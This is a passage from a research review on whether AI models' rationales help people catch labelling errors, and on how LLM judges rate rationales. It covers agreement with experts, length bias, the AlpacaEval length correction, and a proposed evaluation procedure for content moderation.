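*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit on logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers gave 80 people ten multiple-choice questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and selected the questions so that six of the answers were right. Because each question had several options, they counted an error as corrected only if the person rejected the wrong answer and found the right one.

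| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People accepted more of the model's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones when they saw its explanations. This was the only condition in which they beat the model's accuracy of 60%. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

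The same paper found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. With a written explanation, people corrected only 16.2% of the model's errors, the lowest rate of any condition, though the differences between conditions were not quite significant (p = 0.055). In a separate experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

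The difference may come from how easily people could check the explanations. An explanation of a logic question refers to sentences that the reader can reread, while a description of shapes has to be matched to a picture. This could also explain why Marusich and colleagues found no benefit. Their participants could check that a student had missed only two classes, but checking such facts could not establish whether the student had passed.

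By this reasoning, judging whether a film review is positive should be more like answering the LSAT questions, because the evidence is in the text. But the LSAT result comes from only 20 people per condition and needs repeating. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

### Does length help people find errors?

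In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that people catch the most errors when explanations are of medium length. Twenty-four professionals judged GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions, and seven of the answers were wrong. The participants recognised an estimated 54% of the wrong answers with medium-length explanations, compared with 25% with short ones and 31% with long ones.

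However, each question had only one explanation, of between 42 and 150 words, and the researchers sorted these into short, medium and long afterwards. With seven wrong answers spread over three groups, each estimate depends on two or three questions on average, so one or two easy-to-spot errors in the medium group could have produced the result. The 95% intervals also overlap (13% to 42% for short, 36% to 71% for medium and 17% to 49% for long).

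The errors were also unusual because the researchers changed only the final conclusion and left the reasoning intact, so people had to notice that the two didn't match. A model that chooses the wrong label more often gives reasons that fit that label, as the models in Zuo and colleagues' study did.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what kinds of error people miss. They had 800 people each read one explanation of why the behaviour in a picture and a short text was acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations had no flaws. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

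| Flaw in the explanation | People who said it contained an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People who missed a flaw in an explanation agreed with the label nearly as much as those who read a flawless one (4.08 versus 4.21 on a seven-point scale). Those who noticed the flaw agreed less (3.30).

People are worst at noticing what a rationale leaves out, and they notice contradictions and false details more often. This could be a reason to prefer longer rationales, since short ones have to leave things out and longer ones have more room for the errors people notice. But Park and colleagues didn't vary length, so this is only a guess.

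When the wording of explanations was changed from neutral to confident, the share in which people reported errors fell from 47.0% to 40.5%, while their agreement with the label and their trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms.

An older study, *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022), did vary length within items, using highlights. It introduced a model called LimitedInk that can highlight any chosen share of a text. For 100 film reviews, crowdworkers saw only the highlighted words and guessed whether each review was positive or negative.

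When the highlight covered 10% of the review, people guessed right 61% of the time, slightly less often than with the same number of random words (63%). Accuracy rose with longer highlights but levelled off at around 40% of the text. Earlier studies had typically highlighted 10% to 30% of these reviews, on the assumption that shorter highlights are easier to understand.

The invented film review from earlier shows why very short highlights fail. A highlight of 10% of its 20 words contains only two words. If these are "rarely land", a reader will guess that the review is negative, and nothing in the highlight suggests otherwise.

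Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so their experiment didn't test whether people can catch wrong labels. They also hid the text outside the highlights, which made short highlights look worse than they would in normal use. A moderator who can see the whole post loses much less information when the highlight is short.

### Which rationale should a checker get?

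Suppose a model wrongly labels the film review negative. The invented rationales below would each give the reader something different to check.

| Type | Rationale for the wrong label "negative" |
|---|---|
| Short | The plot is thin and the jokes rarely land. |
| Long, one-sided | The review is clearly negative. It opens by criticising the thin plot, then says that the jokes rarely land. Story and humour are both central to a comedy, so these are serious complaints. |
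| Two-sided | The thin plot and weak jokes suggest a negative review. Against this, the writer found the leads so charming that they "never really minded". |

The short rationale is accurate but leaves out the evidence that matters most. It would still suit someone who will read the review anyway, because it shows which words to look at and takes almost no time to read. The tagged passages that saved Snapchat's moderators time worked in much the same way.

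The long one-sided rationale is the worst of the three. It takes longer to read and sounds more certain, but contains no more evidence from the review. Extra length is more useful when it adds steps the reader can check, as the explanations of the logic questions probably did.

Only the two-sided rationale quotes the words that show the label is wrong. It should help most when the reader can't easily find those words alone, for example in a long document or an unfamiliar subject. Its opposing case should quote real evidence or say there is none, because a model told to argue against every label will also object to the right ones. The rationale doesn't need to be faithful for this purpose, since the reader is checking the label and not how the model chose it.

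These recommendations are based on studies of related tasks. None of the experiments here both varied the length of the rationale and had people check labels, some of them wrong, on texts they could read in full. The models are also dated. The newest one whose explanations people read was GPT-5, from 2025. Current models make fewer mistakes, so readers get less practice catching them.

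## Can the quality of rationales be judged at scale?

Testing rationales on readers takes dozens or hundreds of people, and the results cover only the rationales those people read. Anyone who generates thousands of rationales a day needs a cheaper check. The usual one is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare rationales. LLM judges cost far less than people and agree with them almost perfectly on some narrow questions, such as whether a rationale supports its label. They have done much worse on questions that need expertise, and padding a text can make them prefer it.

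### Why is quality hard to judge?

People often give different reasons for the same label, so there is rarely one correct rationale to compare with. Raters also differ in how they judge a rationale. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate how informative and clear explanations were. The workers' agreement was so low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.139) that the researchers hired graduate students instead, trained them, and kept only those who passed a test. The students' alpha was 0.721. Training made the ratings much more consistent, but partly by teaching the students what the researchers considered a good explanation.

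High ratings don't guarantee that an explanation is useful, either. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) gave explanations to a classifier and tested whether they helped it answer more questions correctly. The explanations came from two versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, one trained only to write explanations and the other trained to predict labels as well. Three of the researchers also rated whether each explanation gave a valid line of reasoning. The table shows the results for ECQA, the dataset of everyday multiple-choice questions.

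| Explanations given to the classifier | Rated valid | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.8% |
| From the model that only explains | 28.5% | 46.0% |
| From the model that explains and labels | 10.7% | 46.8% |
| Written by people | 49.0% | 94.5% |

The raters judged nearly three times as many explanations valid from the first model as from the second, but the two models' explanations helped the classifier equally. On e-SNLI, the raters accepted about two-thirds of the models' explanations, but the classifier did slightly worse with them (about 86.5%) than without any (89.8%).

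A rationale that helps a classifier may not help a person. For example, some of ECQA's human explanations merely state that an option is not correct, which gives the classifier the answer but is useless to a reader. The study is also old and used weak models, but it still shows that ratings of rationales can disagree with tests of how useful they are.

The raters agreed less about the human explanations than about the models'. On e-SNLI, their agreement on validity (alpha) was −0.06 for human explanations and at least 0.54 for each model's. Obvious failures are probably easier to agree on than subtle ones. If so, rating will get harder as models' explanations improve.

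### What did a legal expert think of extracted rationales?

Some rationales need an expert to judge them. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) studies a classifier that uses the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether the Court found a violation. The classifier, LEGAL-BERT, is a small model trained on legal text, and its F1 was 0.77.

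Two methods extracted the passages that led to the model's predictions. MaRC searches for a small set of passages that preserves the prediction when the rest of the text is hidden. ISR tries several attribution methods on each case and keeps the passages whose masking changes the prediction most. A legal expert also highlighted passages in the same ten cases, knowing that the Court had found a violation in each.

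A second expert then read all 30 sets of passages without the rest of the case and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. Nine of ISR's ten sets and seven of MaRC's met neither criterion.

Many of the passages were fragments, such as ISR's "agreement . 7 . on" and "000 . 8 . on 28". The first expert had selected whole paragraphs or long stretches of text that told the story in order. MaRC's passages were longer in total than the expert's (5,183 tokens to 3,959), but the extra text didn't make up for this difference.

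MaRC's passages did well on automatic tests of faithfulness. They scored 0.61 for how well they alone preserved the classifier's prediction, compared with 0.25 for random words (higher is better). This is less impressive than it looks, because MaRC selects passages to do well on nearly the same measure. Still, the classifier seems to have relied on text that a lawyer wouldn't accept as a reason.

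The result provides little evidence about explanations from current language models, which write in full sentences. It also depends on one expert's view of ten cases. Namazov and colleagues explain that a larger study would have been too expensive, since this one cost thousands of euros. Four legal experts had worked through twelve pilot decisions just to agree on the guidelines.

### How does an LLM judge work?

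A judge needs a rubric, which is a set of questions with definitions of the possible answers. In the legal study, the prompt contained the relevant article of the European Convention on Human Rights, the numbered passages, and definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient". The model had to give a verdict, a confidence level and an explanation of one to three sentences, without using outside legal knowledge.

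The table shows how a judge might apply a rubric to the previous section's long rationale for the wrong label, "negative". The rationale's argument is that the thin plot and weak jokes are serious faults in a comedy. The judge's answers are invented.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is everything it says about the review true? | Partly | The plot and jokes are described correctly, but the review never calls the film a comedy. |
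| Does it support the label "negative"? | Yes | Both complaints are reasons to call the review negative. |
| Does it deal with evidence for other labels? | No | It leaves out the charming leads and "never really minded". |

A single score from 1 to 5 would hide this rationale's most important problem, the missing evidence. Someone who checks only whether the rationale supports its label would pass it.

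A judge can compare a model's rationale with a human one instead of using a rubric alone. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, do this for hateful memes, but only on one of their three datasets, because the others have no human rationales. They also measure, without a judge, how uncertain the model is about its label after writing a rationale. This uncertainty (entropy) is 0.20 if the model gives "hateful" a probability of 95%, and 0.67 if it gives 60%. The idea is that good reasoning leads to a clear decision. However, a model can also become confident in the wrong label through its reasoning, so when Mei and colleagues use the measure in training, they penalise confident mistakes, which requires knowing the right label.

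In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two rationales for the same item and picks the better one. Models may favour whichever text comes first, so researchers run each comparison twice with the order swapped. A rationale wins if the judge picks it both times, and the result is a tie if the judge picks the first text both times. Elaraby and colleagues used this procedure for GPT-4's ranking of persuasive rationales. Swapping the order does not correct for any preference the judge has for longer rationales.

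Wins and ties can then produce a ranking. In *From Detection to Explanation*, Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) applied Elo, the chess rating system, to people's choices between models' explanations of emotional manipulation in dialogues. Beating a highly rated model earns more points than beating a low-rated one. Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches, so the researchers averaged them over 100 random orders.

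### Do judges agree with experts?

Namazov and colleagues had three open-weight models judge the same 30 sets of passages that their second expert judged. The table gives each model's kappa with the expert, followed by the 95% interval. "With examples" means the prompt included the expert's verdicts and brief comments on other cases.

| Judge | Sufficient? No examples | Sufficient? With examples | Supports a violation? No examples | Supports a violation? With examples |
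|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 (0.05 to 0.71) | 0.30 (0.00 to 0.60) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.60) | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.35) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.53) | 0.20 (−0.14 to 0.55) | 0.03 (−0.18 to 0.29) | 0.13 (−0.13 to 0.41) |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 (−0.35 to 0.31) | 0.20 (−0.15 to 0.53) | −0.23 (−0.55 to 0.10) | 0.15 (−0.13 to 0.42) |

The best result, 0.40, is what researchers usually call fair agreement. But its interval runs from barely above chance to good agreement, so we can't tell from this study whether Llama is a usable judge. Because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, narrowing this one to about 0.1 either side would take roughly 330 sets of passages instead of 30. A sample that large could take the experts weeks, since they needed about an hour per decision in training, when they also rated each passage separately.

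Judges can agree with one another without agreeing with the expert. When the prompt contained polished versions of the expert's comments, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only 0.19 and 0.21 with the expert. Checking the two models only against each other would have made them seem very reliable.

The comparison used only one expert, so we don't know how well two lawyers would have agreed. The models used as judges date from 2023 and 2024, and a current model might do better.

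### A newer judge for a narrower question

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to judge models' explanations in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* Each model is given an image and a message, such as "Make coffee at home", and explains whether the image conveys the message persuasively. The judge checks whether the image supports the explanation's claims, not how convincing the explanation is. In one example, the explanation quotes a sign as "Turn your Clutter into Treasure!", but the sign in the AI-generated image contains garbled words, so the judge should reject the explanation.

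The researchers tested the judge on 300 new rationales, with the majority vote of three people as the standard.

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 238 | 9 |
| Judge rejected | 33 | 20 |

People also accepted 238 of the 247 rationales that the judge accepted, or 96.4%. A judge that approved everything would have scored 90.3%, because people accepted 271 of all 300 rationales. The judge was useful mainly because it caught 20 of the 29 rationales that people rejected. With so few rejected rationales, the 95% interval for this catch rate is wide, from about 51% to 83%.

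The judge and people disagreed on 42 rationales, and in 33 of these cases only the judge rejected the rationale. Lee and colleagues therefore call the judge a conservative screening tool. People accepted most of the rationales it rejected (33 of 53), so discarding them all would throw away many good ones.

The kappa for this table is about 0.41, nearly the same as Llama's best result in the legal study. This estimate is much more precise, however, because it is based on ten times as many items.

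An earlier version of the judge, which used GPT-5 and simpler instructions, had a kappa of only 0.145. Lee and colleagues studied its mistakes, rewrote the instructions, added five examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra, which raised the kappa to 0.418. They made all these changes together, so it isn't clear which of them helped. Tuning a judge on the data used to test it can make it look better than it is, but the kappa was similar on 300 new rationales, which suggests that the improvement was real.

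Model judges did far better at deciding whether a rationale supports its own label. GPT-5's kappa with people was 0.992, and a much smaller model's was 0.973. People also rarely disagreed with each other on this question. But a rationale can support a wrong label, so although this question is the easiest to automate, the answer is little help in deciding whether to accept the label.

### What does judging cost?

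Lee and colleagues estimate that their judge takes two seconds and costs $0.017 per rationale. They estimate that human rating costs $0.60 per rationale, assuming three raters each spend a minute at $12 an hour. For 10,000 rationales, the judge would cost $170 and the raters $6,000, not counting recruitment and training.

Using both the judge and human reviewers may be the best value. If the judge screened all 10,000 rationales and people checked only the ones it rejected (about 1,770 at the rate in the table), the total cost would be around $1,230. The reviewers would restore good rationales that the judge had rejected. About 300 bad ones would still be accepted, compared with about 970 with no screening.

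The saving depends on the task. One minute may be enough to compare a short rationale with an image, but not to assess a court case. Huang and colleagues paid trained students $450 to rate 300 explanations, or $1.50 per explanation for three ratings, while the ratings from GPT-3.5 cost $2 in total.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether better-rated rationales are more useful for training smaller models. A GPT-5 judge scored flawed rationales from 1 to 5, and GPT-5 rewrote any that scored below 4 until they passed. Training on the improved set raised accuracy by 0.8 and 0.5 percentage points for two models and lowered it by 1.3 and 1.6 points for two others.

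One rewritten rationale shows how this could happen. The message is "Clean your home's windows", and the image shows a despairing person in a filthy room. According to the original rationale, the mess and despair distract from the message. The rewrite adds that dirty windows and cleaning supplies are clearly visible. The rewrite is more accurate but makes a weaker case for the label "unpersuasive".

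### Do judges prefer longer texts?

Length bias means that a judge prefers a longer text for its length, not for what the extra words add. The direct test is to pad a text with repetition and see whether the verdicts change.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, did this with document summaries, which raise the same problem as rationales. A model wrote two paraphrases of each summary, and the researchers added redundant text to one. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were then given three kinds of prompt and chose the better version or declared a tie.

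| Prompt | Increase in the padded version's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Choose the better summary and explain why | 4 to 11 percentage points |
| Judge accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, then choose | 9 to 14 points |
| Write notes with quotations first, score from the notes, then choose | 0 to 2 points |

Listing criteria made the bias worse, even though one criterion was conciseness. The judges may have counted repetition as completeness. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and small models like these may be more prone to this bias than current ones.

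A language model whose ratings match people's can still favor longer rationales, because people seem to favor them too. In Wardatzky and colleagues' study of film recommendations, both people and language models gave longer explanations higher ratings.

### How does the length correction work?

In 2024, the developers of AlpacaEval, an automatic ranking of chatbots, introduced a correction for length bias. Their judge compares each chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. A regression then estimates how much of the chatbot's success goes with longer answers, and predicts how often it would win if the lengths were equal. A simplified version for rationales from models A and B is

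log-odds that A wins = a + b × (words in A − words in B)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. The term a is A's advantage at equal length, and b is the effect of each extra word. AlpacaEval's version also accounts for each prompt's difficulty and limits the influence of very large differences in length.

Suppose a judge compares 300 pairs of rationales, in three equal groups. In the invented results below, a is 0.2 and b is 0.02.

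| A is longer by | Log-odds that A wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 words | 0.2 | 55% |
| 30 words | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 69% |
| 60 words | 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.4 | 80% |

A's overall win rate is 68%. Setting the difference in length to zero gives a length-controlled win rate of 55%, so the correction attributes 13 percentage points to length.

Whether those points were due to bias depends on what the extra words contain. In the experiment proposed earlier for the film review, the padded explanation and the one with a real second reason are both 18 words longer than the original, so the correction would lower their log-odds by the same amount. This would remove the unfair advantage that padding gives the first explanation, but also the advantage the other deserves for its second reason.

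For this reason, Halimeh and colleagues chose not to adjust their main results for length. The corrected win rate estimates only how A would do if its rationales were no longer than B's and kept the same advantage per word. It is useful for detecting padding, but not for deciding whether A's extra evidence is worth reading. It is also unreliable if A's rationales are nearly always longer, because it then rests on few pairs of equal length.

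Reporting both win rates is better than reporting either alone. If they differ a lot, people can read a sample of the longer rationales and count how many of the extra sentences give a new reason.

### Can a judge's explanation be trusted?

A judge usually explains its verdict, and the explanation is a rationale with all the problems described so far. Tapwal and colleagues call it rationalisation when a verdict depends on something irrelevant but the explanation attributes it to quality. For example, a judge might choose the padded summary and praise its "detail". When the researchers padded one summary, the share of explanations with wording that fitted the padding was 30% to 55% with the plain prompt, 48% to 70% with the list of criteria, and 15% to 26% with notes first.

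The researchers also told the judges that one summary came from a language model and the other from older software. The labels were meaningless, since both summaries had the same content from the same model. When the researchers swapped the labels, judges with the plain prompt or the list of criteria changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, while those that wrote notes first changed 5% to 22%.

Being corrected may itself have prompted the judges to reconsider, so these changes don't necessarily show that they were following the labels. When the labels were the wrong way round from the start, judges with the plain prompt hardly moved towards the summary that the labels favoured.

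The measurements of the explanations are harder to accept. Even when a label left the verdict unchanged, the reported change in the explanation was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, the two explanations would have to be close to opposite in meaning, which is very unlikely for the same verdict on the same texts. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. A separate score for whether the wording favoured the label was at most about 0.43, below the 0.5 that would mean no leaning either way.

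Writing notes first is still a sensible precaution. The judge quotes evidence for each criterion, then scores the texts using only those notes. This leaves the judge less room to invent reasons for a choice it has already made. In Tapwal and colleagues' test without labels, judges using this method called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie, which was correct because the summaries were equivalent. The results don't show how often the method would miss a real difference between two rationales.

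### How fine should the rating scale be?

Huang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 300 human-written explanations with those of their trained students. The explanations covered sentence pairs, political claims and hateful posts. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7, which the researchers then merged into two or three levels.

| Explanations of | F1 with two levels: informative / clear | F1 with three levels: informative / clear |
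|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.64 / 0.77 |
| Political claims | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.90 |
| Hateful posts | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.81 |

Agreement between human and model ratings was lowest on the full seven-point scale and higher when levels were merged, partly because merging removes small differences. If a person rates an explanation 6 and the model rates it 5, they disagree on the seven-point scale but agree that the quality is high.

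Chance agreement also rises when there are fewer levels. For hateful posts, GPT-3.5's two-level scores were only 0.01 above the paper's baseline for informativeness and 0.01 below it for clarity, because nearly all the explanations had high ratings. With three levels, its scores were 0.13 and 0.10 above the baseline. In four of the six comparisons, its lead over the baseline was larger with three levels than with two. A judge can therefore score high on a coarse scale because there was little to distinguish.

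A two-level rating scale is enough to screen out bad rationales, but it can't show which of two acceptable rationales is better. Pairwise comparison is better for that choice, and Huang and colleagues found that it improved GPT-3.5's agreement with people.

GPT-3.5 also rated every explanation three times. Its ratings agreed with one another about as well as those of three different students did (an alpha of 0.743 against 0.721). Averaging repeated ratings reduces random variation, but it can't remove a bias that affects every rating.

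### A workable procedure

Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts, each with a label and a rationale from two models, and wants to choose which model's rationales to show its moderators.

Judging rationales at scale should start with separate questions instead of an overall score. For each rationale, an LLM judge can quote the relevant parts of the post and then answer three yes-or-no questions: is everything the rationale says about the post true, does it support the label, and does it mention the strongest evidence against the label? In Markiewicz and colleagues' study, completeness and soundness influenced people's preferences more than comprehensibility did. An overall score would mix such qualities, and a long rationale can seem complete just because it is long.

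The judge should compare the two models on pairs of rationales whose lengths are within about 20% of each other, the limit that Elaraby and colleagues used. It should see each pair in both orders. The platform should also report the result for all pairs, including those with unmatched lengths, since one model may write longer rationales because it finds more evidence. If too few pairs are close enough in length, both models can write a second set with the same word limit.

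People then need to rate a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. A purely random sample may contain very few bad rationales, as Lee and colleagues' did, so it is better to draw 200 that the judge accepted and 200 that it rejected. Suppose the judge accepted 8,000 rationales from one model, and people reject 8 of the 200 drawn from these. The estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 8%, so probably about 160 to 620 of the 8,000 are bad. At least two people should rate each sampled rationale, to show how much agreement is reasonable to expect from the judge. The platform should repeat this check whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt.

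The last step is to test how the rationales affect moderators' decisions. Moderators decide whether to keep labels, some of which are wrong, after seeing one model's rationales, the other model's, or none. The platform then compares how often each group accepts right labels and wrong ones. This test needs a lot of data. With 100 decisions on wrong labels in each group, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance, and with 400, a difference of up to about 7 points could be. If one model's rationales win the judge's comparisons but lead moderators to accept more wrong labels, the platform should choose the other model.
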